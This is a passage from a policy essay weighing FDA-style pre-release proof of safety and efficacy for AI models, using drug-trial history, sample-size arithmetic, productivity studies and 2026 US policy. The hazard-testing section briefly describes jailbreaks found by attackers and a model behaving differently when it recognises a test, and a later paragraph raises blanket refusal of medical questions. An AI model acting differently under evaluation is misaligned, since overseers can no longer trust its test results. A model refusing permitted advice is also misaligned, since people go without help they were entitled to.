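But Peltzman probably underestimated the law's benefits. His test for waste assumes that doctors notice when a drug does not work, yet thousands kept prescribing Panalba, which expert reviewers found ineffective as a combination, so steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works. He also left combination drugs like Panalba out of most of his calculations, although the American Medical Association's reviewers were especially critical of them. He studied only new drugs, so he gave the law no credit for the more than 1,000 old ones that the FDA later removed.

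Together, these studies make a good case that the 1962 rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug and delayed some useful drugs. They do not settle whether patients lost more than they gained.

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a use the FDA has never reviewed. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) compares this nearly unregulated market with the regulated one in arguing that the agency does more harm than good. But a drug prescribed off-label has already passed a safety review and been shown to work for at least one use. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. Those vaccines still went through large controlled trials, so their success supports reviewing evidence faster rather than doing without it.

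Such delays would hurt AI developers more than drug companies. A good drug stays useful for decades, but AI companies often replace their best models within months, so a 27-month review could take longer than the model would have been in use. The cost of proof may also fall hardest on small companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinationals as regulation tightened.

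### What buyers can judge for themselves

Whether a market can do without prior proof depends largely on whether buyers learn the quality of what they have bought. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it, as with a restaurant meal, and a credence good if they cannot judge its quality even afterwards. Car repair is an example of a credence good, because a driver usually cannot tell whether the part a mechanic replaced would have lasted.

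Many medicines are close to being credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Seidman explains that the doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and generally learns little from watching patients without a large controlled experiment, so the doctor relies heavily on the manufacturer. Peltzman's own figures suggest that doctors do learn, but slowly. The 16 drugs from 1960–62 that he classed as wasteful lost about 13% of their market share each year, a rate that would leave them with about two-thirds of their original share after three years.

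An AI coding assistant is mostly an experience good, because a programmer who runs the code soon sees whether it works. She can also try a rival product on the same task and cancel the subscription she likes less. By the time a government trial finished, the developer would probably have released a new version.

A medical triage tool asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. Suppose it tells 10,000 people to stay at home and 20 of them need urgent care. The other 9,980 get better and think the advice was good. If a worse tool missed 40 urgent cases, 9,960 people would think the same. Few users of either tool could tell which one they had. The family of someone who died at home might never learn whether a hospital could have saved him, and people sent to hospital unnecessarily might be grateful for the tool's caution. Showing the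 difference between the tools would take a controlled trial with thousands of users.

The argument against requiring proof of efficacy is therefore strong for the coding assistant and weak for the triage tool. But a single product can have some qualities that users can judge for themselves and others that they can't. Code that runs as expected may contain a security flaw that the programmer doesn't notice until somebody exploits it.

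### Lawsuits, insurance and action against false claims

Opponents of requiring proof before release can still support holding developers liable for harm. Under liability law, a developer can release a product when it likes but must compensate the people it injures. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it knows more about its product than a regulator does. Courts also judge harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict every possible misuse.

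The same feature is the main weakness of liability, since victims must be injured before they can sue. Hinton objects that the world treated thalidomide this way, and his objection is hard to answer when the injury is death. Victims also have to show what caused their injury. Users of the triage tool would struggle to do so because it is a credence good, whose quality they can't judge even after using it. Seidman notes that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was difficult to use against makers of prescription drugs, and that fear for their reputations did not seem to restrain them enough either. In the lightly regulated markets of Latin America, drug companies made bigger claims and disclosed fewer hazards than in the United States.

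Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But if the developer has $5 billion, its expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend millions making the model safer.

A government could close that gap by requiring developers to carry insurance for the full amount. The insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year, and it could offer a discount to developers who tested their models well. It would in effect be a private gatekeeper, but one that loses money from both kinds of mistake, since it gives up premiums if it turns away a safe model and pays claims if it accepts a dangerous one. The premium would be hard to set. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of past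 accidents, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium should be ten times as high. An insurer that underestimates the risk may itself be unable to pay.

Instead of requiring proof of efficacy before release, regulators can act against false claims, as the FTC did in its cases against DoNotPay and Workado. A triage tool falsely advertised as accurate would be an obvious target, but it would stay on sale until officials had found the false claim and proved their case.

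Governments can also punish people who misuse AI. That deters some criminals, though probably not a hostile state or a terrorist who expects to die.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

In 2026 the White House considered requiring proof of safety before release and decided against it within a month. In April Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on such models. According to MeriTalk, he said developers should release them only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He was talking only about safety, but the FDA also requires evidence that a drug works.

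The White House began to back away that evening, when its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The next day a senior official said that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted partnership with companies, according to Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

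The order that officials then drafted was much milder than Hassett's remark. It asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, but they could refuse. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Trump had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a former AI adviser he still listened to. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

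Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* finds it largely the same as the leaked draft, except that it cuts the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

### What the order says about licensing

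The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* describes this as 30 days before public release, but the order places the 30 days before the earlier, limited release to trusted partners.

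The order sets no standard that a model must meet and does not say what should happen if the government finds something alarming. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order. A developer that takes part must provide access but does not have to prove anything, and developers can release their models without taking part.

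The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements. This prevents officials from citing the section as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not stop Congress from creating one or a later president from signing a different order. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote on the day of the signing that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, which overstates what the order does.

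Sacks had reportedly told Trump in May that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Earlier that month he had argued on Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months anyway. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), he thought the sensible response was to strengthen America's computer systems instead of constraining its companies.

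His worry about voluntary review is reasonable as a prediction. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, also says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. His point about China is a good reason to repair vulnerable systems quickly, but early access can help with that, because defenders can use a model to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers have it. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

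*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) answers Sacks most directly. The two legal scholars accept that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, and that a company that waits for a review ships later than one that doesn't. They cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, about two other models would launch while a company held its own back for 30 days. They think the delay is worth accepting, because a government with no settled procedure will still intervene after a serious attack, and will do it in a panic. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the existing back-channel arrangements "opaque and essentially lawless".

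Görgen criticises the plan because the NSA would test models in secret, and the public would not learn what it found. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian agency whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

Part of Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning soon came true. Later in June, before the agencies' 60 days were up, the commerce secretary used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. The licensing clause did not prevent this because the secretary's power came from a different law.

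## Whether a general-purpose model can be shown to work

A trial can usually show whether a product with one job works, and people who want AI companies to prove that their products work assume that a trial could do the same for those products. But the model behind a chatbot has hundreds of jobs, and its maker may not have promised that it does any of them well, as the AI Now Institute concedes. Supporters and opponents of a drug-style rule therefore disagree about whether it would be feasible for such a model.

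### What a trial needs

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to a telephone advice line, where nurses decide whether callers should go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. Researchers testing it must first write down what it will be used for, such as helping nurses advise adults but not children. The nurses and callers in the trial must resemble those at the advice lines the company will sell to. The researchers then randomly choose which nurses get the assistant, while the rest work as they do now. The endpoint is the share of callers who got the right advice, as later judged by doctors who don't know which nurses had the assistant.

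The researchers also have to decide how many calls to include. Say that nurses give the right advice 80% of the time, and the company claims that the assistant raises this to 85%. A small trial could easily miss the improvement, or show one that isn't there because one group happened to get easier calls. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none (a two-sided 5% test). They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size claimed (80% power). The usual formula for the number of calls in each group is:

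n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much results vary by chance from one call to the next. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small improvements take far more cases to detect than large ones:

| Without the AI system | With it | Cases needed in each group |
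|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 90% correct | About 200 |
| 80% correct | 85% correct | About 900 |
| 80% correct | 82.5% correct | About 3,800 |
| 0.4% of urgent cases missed | 0.2% missed | About 11,700 |

The last row compares the two triage tools that few users could tell apart. Both miss so few urgent cases that a trial would need more than 23,000 people to show which is better.

These figures assume that the calls are independent, but some nurses are better than others. If each nurse takes 20 calls and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between nurses, the trial needs nearly twice as many calls, or about 1,760 calls and 88 nurses in each group. A large advice line could still manage that.

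### Three hundred trials

Running a trial of this size for each of 300 uses would take 540,000 cases. If an expert spent ten minutes judging each case, the total would be 90,000 hours. That is about a year of full-time work for 50 people, which the largest AI companies could afford.

Running so many trials would also produce some false successes. At the usual 2.5% false-positive rate, a model that helped with none of the 300 uses would still appear to help with seven or eight. The developer could advertise those and leave out the rest, unless the regulator made it register every trial in advance.

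Running one trial with cases from all the uses mixed together would be cheaper. Suppose the model raises the share of correct decisions by ten percentage points in 200 uses and lowers it by five points in the other 100. The average gain is five points, which a trial with 900 cases in each group could detect. But each use would contribute only about three cases to each group, too few to show in which uses the model had made decisions worse. A hospital considering one use could not tell from the average whether the model would make its decisions better or worse.

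Even if somebody could list all the uses, some have no obvious outcome to measure. If a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening, researchers could measure whether she feels less lonely or whether she sees her friends less often, and one measurement might suggest that the chatbot helps her while the other suggests that it harms her.

### The model's score and the user's result

Developers would find it much easier to test the model alone, because they can run it through thousands of exam questions in an afternoon and publish the score. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study of medical advice, shows how misleading such a score can be.

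Bean and colleagues used ten written descriptions of medical problems to test 1,298 people, who had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models alone were right about what the patient should do in 56.3% of cases, and people using them were right in less than 44.2%, again no better than the control group.

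The models had the medical knowledge, but participants left out details that mattered or did not take up correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the results did not predict how real people would fare. The models date from 2024 and the participants were only imagining an illness, so a newer model with real patients might do better. A developer would need another trial with people to find out, since the models in this one already had nearly perfect scores for naming the condition on their own.

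*SymptomAI* (2026) shows that a company could recruit enough people for such a trial. It randomly assigned 13,917 Americans, through the Fitbit health app, to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. The researchers expected that telling a chatbot to ask follow-up questions would make its list of possible diagnoses more accurate, which might correct one of the problems in Bean's study. But because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can show which version is best but not whether any of them is better than a search engine.

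Emergency departments face a similar problem with triage software. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) includes a test on 10,030 past cases, in which the software did not have to question patients. The nurses who originally rated the urgency of those cases could see the patients and check their pulse and blood pressure, but the software could not. According to the paper, a tool that is accurate on past cases may still be unsuitable if it is hard to fit into the department's work, burdens patients, or is not trusted by staff.

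### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers seem better placed than patients to judge the help they get. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools saved programmers time.

Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues randomly chose whether the developers could use AI on each task. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, but AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before the random assignment and measuring how long it took.

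The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found early signs that an AI agent working alone could often get the main part of a task right while leaving out tests and documentation that the project required. A benchmark that checked only the main part would have counted such work as a success.

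Sixteen people are a small sample, and they knew their projects unusually well, which left the AI less to add. Becker and colleagues say that beginners on unfamiliar code might well have gained, so a result from one group of users may not hold for another doing the same job. The trial also weakens the argument that programmers can judge a coding assistant for themselves, because although they can tell whether the code runs, these developers did not know whether they had saved time. Some did say that working with AI took less effort, and they might reasonably pay for that.

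The tools have improved since then, but METR has had trouble measuring by how much. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

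METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

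Self-reports are less credible, though easier to collect. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

METR's difficulty is a reason to run trials before a product becomes popular. Before releasing a new model, a developer can give early access to a randomly chosen group of volunteers while the others keep using last year's model. Nobody has to give up AI, and the trial makes the comparison that buyers care about. It would not show whether AI is better than no AI, but few people would still be asking that about programming.

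### The endpoint decides the verdict

Even a perfect measurement of speed would leave open whether faster programmers produce more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of developers who adopted AI tools with that of similar developers who had not. For the most advanced tools, the effect depended heavily on what they counted:

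| Endpoint | Effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 30% more |

AI looks even better when the endpoint is narrower. Quartz (2026) reports that the same study found a 741% increase in lines of code and a 20% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use. According to MIT Sloan, downloads and user reviews did not keep pace with the extra releases.

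Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the parts of the job that people still have to do, which delay the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, far enough below 1 that more of one adds little without more of the other. As a rough illustration, if the two contribute equally at the start, the standard economic formula implies that tripling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by only about 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%.

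On these figures, a claim that a tool helps programmers write more code would pass an efficacy test. A claim that it leads to more finished software would also pass, but with a much smaller effect, and a claim that the public gets more use out of software would fail. Drug law lets the company choose the claim, and an AI developer under the same rule would naturally choose the first. Lines of code would then be a surrogate endpoint, as blood sugar was for tolbutamide.

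The last claim may be too much to require. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one and leave total use unchanged. A program that a company writes for its own accountants will never appear in an app store. The study was also not randomised, and programmers may adopt a new tool just before a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is.

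### What American device rules secure

Many AI products in medicine already need a regulator's permission, so the field shows what evidence companies produce when permission is required. The FDA regulates most of these products as medical devices, under different rules from drugs. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

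They found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. In 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and in three it was a process measure, such as how smoothly the work went. The remaining three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. Only nine trials enrolled more than 500 people, whereas detecting the rise from 80% to 85% on the advice line takes about 1,800 calls.

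The count may miss some evidence, because Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on public registries and did not search systematically for unregistered studies or trials that companies kept to themselves. Some devices may also not need a trial that counts deaths. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and if a program only claims to make a scan sharper, the equivalent of the drug-law test is whether it does. But a program that claims to find tumours is useful only if doctors then treat patients differently, and accuracy alone cannot show that they do.

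Companies have skipped these trials legally. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and needs a clinical trial only if it cannot show this in other ways. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* notes that a device with no equivalent on the market must go through one of two stricter procedures. Of the 691 AI devices counted in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 had used the 510(k) route. Just over half had published any details of a study, and only six of those studies were randomised trials.

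Comparing a new device with a predicate is weak evidence that it works if nobody tested the predicate properly. Rodrigo Gameiro, a doctor studying biomedical informatics at Harvard, is tracing these chains of comparison backwards. He told Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, that one recent authorisation led back to a product already on sale in 1976, when the modern device rules began. After 1962 the FDA required manufacturers to produce evidence that their old drugs worked, but this old device still served as the starting point for new ones. Quality can also decline along a chain. If each new device is one percentage point less accurate than the last, the individual comparisons may not reveal the decline, but the tenth new device will be ten points less accurate than the original.

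Testing a device without its user is also common. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 devices and found that only 56 (8%) had been tested with a person using them. Bean's study shows that the other tests could have missed mistakes people make when they use a device's advice. Radiologists are far better than the public at using medical advice, but they can still ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one.

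### An exam for chatbots

Few AI medical devices on the market so far use generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate those that do. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this is difficult because ordinary medical software does a fixed job with predictable inputs, while a chatbot may answer similar questions differently, and testing every possible conversation may be impractical.

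The FDA's idea is to examine a device somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. A new doctor passes exams and works under supervision before practising, without being tested on every disease. A generative AI device would first go through benchmarking, which means standard tests of its medical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety. The company would then have to confirm that the device works in clinical conditions.

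An exam tells us something about a doctor because long experience shows that people who pass can usually also question a patient and explain a treatment. Nobody has that experience with chatbots, and in Bean's study the inference failed. A great deal therefore depends on the second stage. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, list several methods that the FDA is considering for it:

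- A company could run the device on records of real patients.
- In a "shadow deployment", the device works alongside staff without affecting anyone's care.
- The device could interact with standardised patients, who play a set role.
- Clinicians could judge its answers.
- The company could run a prospective study, following patients from the start.

The first two methods can show whether a device gives good answers, but not whether patients do better, because nobody acts on those answers. Someone playing a patient may also describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. A prospective study with a control group could show whether patients do better, but the FDA says it may not always need a prospective study. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the paper doesn't specify endpoints or sample sizes. It also doesn't explain how a company should set a pass mark for a device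 whose answers vary.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Lenz has seen the agency suggest this trade-off for other devices and then be reluctant to accept it. Monitoring would catch a device that got worse, for instance after another company updated the model inside it. But if every patient uses the device, there is no control group, so even years of steady results would not show that it was ever better than ordinary care.

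None of this is policy. The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* for discussion only and took comments until 19 October 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

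### Proving one use at a time

The discussion paper suggests a compromise on general-purpose models. Covington reports that a medical device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the model inside it. A regulator could extend this beyond medicine by letting developers release a general model without proof of efficacy and requiring proof from any company that sells it for a particular high-stakes use. Each trial would have a stated use, a population and an endpoint, as a drug trial does, and no company would have to test all 300 uses before selling the model for one.

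This rule would cover the advice line's assistant but not an ordinary chatbot that uses the same model, even if someone at home asks it the same question. The chatbot's maker has not claimed that it can do triage, so the maker would have nothing to prove. Off-label prescribing leaves a similar gap, but a doctor who knows the patient chooses the drug. The rule could push people towards untested advice, because a company that named a medical use would have to pay for a trial, while a rival selling "a helpful assistant" would not.

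Other uses would escape because the law does not cover them. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to offer personal wellness advice and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first. The FDA is also running a pilot scheme that lets some companies collect evidence from real use without first getting authorisation. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Its patients may provide useful evidence, but they receive the therapy before it has been shown to work.

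A conversation can also move beyond the use that was tested. Arnold & Porter note the FDA's concern that a chatbot may start with general information and gradually move to telling the patient what to do. A trial of its general information would provide little evidence about the later instructions. Some uses are too rare to test in the usual way. If a disease has 300 new patients a year, a trial with two groups of 900 would have to enroll every new patient for six years.

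Many of the untested uses, such as writing birthday poems, would be harmless. To find the others, a regulator could look at what people do with a model instead of what its maker claims. The developer could sample conversations and count how many users ask about symptoms, debts or legal disputes. The regulator could then require trials of the ten most common uses in which a wrong answer does serious harm and the user is unlikely to notice the error. At 1,800 cases each, these trials would need 18,000 cases, one-thirtieth of the number for all 300 uses.

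A developer might respond by making its chatbot refuse medical questions, which would be cheaper than a trial. People who can't easily see a doctor would then lose a source of advice. A trial would be needed to measure how much they would lose, and in Bean's study, people who weren't assigned a chatbot did at least as well as those who were.

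## Whether the absence of a hazard can be shown

A developer that tests a model for hazards usually hopes to find nothing, unlike researchers who test whether a system works. If 300 attempts to get a model's help with a cyberattack all fail, the model may be unable to help. But it may help once in every 500 attempts on average, in which case 300 failures in a row are more likely than not.

Testers can't prove that a model is unable to help with a dangerous task, however many times it fails, because a single later success would show that it can. No developer could therefore comply with a law that required proof that a hazard is absent. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem by setting a limit in advance and asking the company to show that any harm is smaller than the limit.

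### The rule of three

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers exclude any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest value they can't exclude, which is roughly 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

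| Clean runs | Rates that testers can exclude | Dangerous runs still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | Up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | Up to 100 |

By the same arithmetic, a developer would have to wait 30 million years to confirm a risk of one in ten million a year.

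Automated tests can reach the 300,000 runs in the table's bottom row. If each run takes two hours, 1,000 computers can finish them in 25 days. But nobody could recruit 300,000 volunteers for a study of how much a model helps beginners.

These figures are the best case for the developer, because they assume that the runs are independent and resemble what people will do with the model. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten exercises with 30 attempts at each. If a model that fails an exercise once almost always fails it again, the developer has in effect run ten trials, and ten clean trials exclude only rates above 26%.

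Realistic sampling is even harder. Testers can't sample requests the way a pollster draws random names from the electoral roll, because nobody has a list of the requests that future users will make, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's refusals. Testers who try 100,000 phrasings will probably find none that work. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and publish it for others, so a success rate of one in a million among testers could become nearly 100% among attackers.

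Clymer and colleagues call rare inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically "black swans". They also warn that users may together put far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks, which are requests that get round a model's refusals. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### How the FDA ruled out heart attacks

People with diabetes often have heart attacks whatever drug they take, so the makers of a new diabetes drug can't expect a trial with no heart attacks. They have to show that the drug causes few or no additional ones.

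Until 2008, companies won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar. The trials typically lasted six months and often left out people with heart disease (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016, *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*). In 2007, a pooled analysis of 43 fairly small trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone, found a 43% higher risk of heart attack among patients who took it. In July 2008, an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 2 to recommend long-term heart trials, or equivalent evidence, for all new drugs of this kind.

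FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set the limits. They applied to the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease among patients on the new drug, divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.3 means that the rate is 30% higher. Because any trial gives only an estimate, the FDA looked at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the results:

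| Top of the range | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Gather more evidence before applying, if necessary from a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Generally run another trial after approval, to bring the top of the range below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally nothing more about the heart |

For drugs in the lower two rows, the FDA still had to find that the benefits justified the risks. It also warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the top of the range was below 1.8.

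Under this rule, a company gains nothing by running a trial that is too small. Few patients means few heart attacks, which gives a wide range whose top will probably exceed the limit. The usual formula for the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths that a trial must record is:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln limit)²

The 4 comes from dividing the patients equally between two groups, and the 1.96 comes from the 95% range. The 1.28 gives a harmless drug a 90% chance of passing. A limit of 1.8 requires about 120 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 610. Hirshberg and Katz give a similar figure of 600–700 for the stricter limit in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, a company could observe about 610 by following about 10,000 patients for three years.

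Trials of that size are expensive. The trade publication Pink Sheet (2008) reported an estimate that a company might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, for a total of $120 million to $180 million. The actual trials were larger, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people. Hirshberg and Katz, who worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and feared that it would leave less money for investigating other risks.

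The trials also took a long time. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* describes the trial of liraglutide, a drug the FDA approved in 2010. The trial enrolled 9,340 people in 32 countries, and its results came out in 2016. Doctors could prescribe the drug for about six years before its maker had the evidence to exclude the stricter limit.

By mid-2016 companies had completed six of these trials, with almost 50,000 patients, and all six drugs had met the limit. Two of the drugs also protected the heart. Empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease by 38%, and liraglutide cut the combined number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 13%. The FDA later approved both for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing*. The trials were able to show these benefits, though they were designed to test for a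 hazard, because they measured what happened to patients instead of a surrogate.

A third drug, saxagliptin, met the FDA's limit, but its trial found more hospital admissions for heart failure, a harm the limit did not cover. A larger trial of a similar drug found no such increase, so it remained unclear what the result meant.

Experts disagreed about whether the trials were worth the money. Steven Nissen, a Cleveland Clinic doctor who had helped design the policy, told Regier and colleagues that he would "fight like a demon" to keep it. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association thought the trials had cost an enormous amount and taught doctors very little about heart disease. By then the FDA had cleared rosiglitazone, the drug that started the dispute.

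In 2018 an FDA panel voted to keep the trials but improve them, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. Two years later the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance anyway. No trial had found a higher risk of heart attacks or similar events, it explained in the draft guidance FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It now proposed minimum amounts of testing:

- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug
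- at least 1,500 patients who take it for a year
- at least 500 patients who take it for two years

The draft also called for minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 1,500 patients probably affects fewer than 0.2% of them. This is useful for rare side effects that hardly anyone has without the drug, but less useful for ruling out a modest rise in heart attacks. If 2% of patients a year have a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 in a control group would yield about 160 events, enough to test against the old limit of 1.8 but far too few for a limit of 1.3.

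The FDA relaxed its demands because a decade of reassuring trials suggested that the next diabetes drug was less likely to carry the hazard. AI developers can't rely on past results in the same way, because each new frontier model is usually more capable than the last. A hazard that was absent from five earlier models may well appear in the sixth.

### A drug known to affect the heart

A limit on the top of the range screens out trials that are too small, but not trials with inaccurate measurements. If technicians misread the heart tracings, even a large trial of a dangerous drug may find no effect. Regulators solved that problem in a test for another kind of heart trouble.

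The QT interval is the time that the heart's main pumping chambers take to fire electrically and then recharge. Some drugs lengthen it, which occasionally leads to torsade de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance that can kill. The disturbance is too rare to count in an ordinary trial, so researchers measure the QT interval as a surrogate.

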